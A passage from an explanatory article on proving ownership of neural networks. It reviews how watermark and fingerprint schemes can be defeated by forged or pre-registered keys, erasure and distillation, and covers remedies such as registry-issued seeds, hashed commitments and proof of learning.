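| CIFAR-10 network | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Network for ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon's Rekognition service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

The strict threshold is the lowest score among copies the judge has made from a marked model. The moderate threshold is the average of the scores of copies and unrelated models. All six schemes that Liu and Zhang tested failed at the moderate threshold. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, excluding the time to train the accuser's models.

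Fingerprints have the same problem. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, made images so easy that unrelated models all classify them correctly with very high confidence. One fingerprint method treats a small distance between two models' outputs as evidence of copying. On a set of dog pictures, the attack cut the distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. Their remedy requires the outputs to match a signature fixed in advance, and they report that this stopped every false claim they tried.

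These results don't carry over directly to weights. Networks that learn the same task respond similarly to many inputs, but training from different random starting points puts similar features in different neurons. A random key registered in advance should therefore match about half the bits of an unrelated model. Liu and Zhang exclude watermarks in weights from their analysis because, they say, attackers can easily remove them.

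An accuser who designs the key may do better. Suppose a type of layer usually has a slightly negative average weight after training. In the Uchida scheme, a key column of equal positive numbers would then give a 0 on most such layers, and a column of equal negative numbers would give a 1. An accuser could build a key for any watermark this way and register both years before the target model exists. In NeuralMark, the accuser could still predict the extracted bits but couldn't make the key hash to them.

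MeMark looks vulnerable to a version of this. In one of Riaño and colleagues' test networks, neurons fired only about 20% of the time without a watermark. An accuser who registered a watermark of 32 zeros would expect about 26 bits to match on a similar network, above the threshold of 22 used there, although the full test also checks the model's outputs. None of the 30,000 random keys the team tried on SpikeGPT passed, but random keys contain about as many ones as zeros, so they don't test this attack. Computing the bits from a hash, as NeuralMark does, would prevent it.

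A date is therefore good evidence only if the claimant had no freedom to design the key. One solution is to let the registry choose it. Li and Chang mention an earlier proposal for a trusted third party to issue all valid image watermarks. That scheme is provably secure, but they question whether it would withstand attackers who probe the system. Liu and Zhang suggest that the judge could generate the trigger images. For weights, the registry could issue a random seed before training, and the owner would compute the key and watermark from it. The drawback is that every owner has to contact the registry for every model, even if no dispute arises.

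Liu and Zhang also suggest that the judge test the evidence on independently trained models and reject it if it identifies them all as stolen. For watermarks in weights, this test takes little effort when unrelated models of the same design are publicly available. The verifier can run the key on each model, and the detection rate should be close to 50%.

### Erased marks and missing registrations

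The registered key still has to detect the watermark in the suspect model. If a thief has erased the watermark, the owner can open the commitment, but this proves only that they once registered a key. Registration also cannot link a distilled network to the owner of the original. In Riaño and colleagues' test, 53% of the watermark bits were wrong in a student network that performed almost as well as the original.

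A dated hash of the model helps more when the thief erased the mark but kept most of the weights. The owner can produce the registered file, and the verifier can compare it directly with the suspect model. Close similarity shows that one is a copy of the other, and the date suggests which came first. For fingerprints, Liu and Zhang propose committing to the model alone and generating the evidence only if a dispute arises.

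Opening a commitment reveals the key unless the owner uses a zero-knowledge proof, so an owner with several releases should register a separate key for each.

An owner who registers after release can still defeat anyone who forges a key later, but not a thief who registered first. An owner who never registered has to rely on other evidence, such as proof of learning, which Liu and Zhang discuss. The owner saves intermediate versions of the model during training, along with the data used between them, so that a judge can repeat the steps. This works only if the suspect model is identical to the owner's, and other researchers have shown how to fake such records with less work than training takes.
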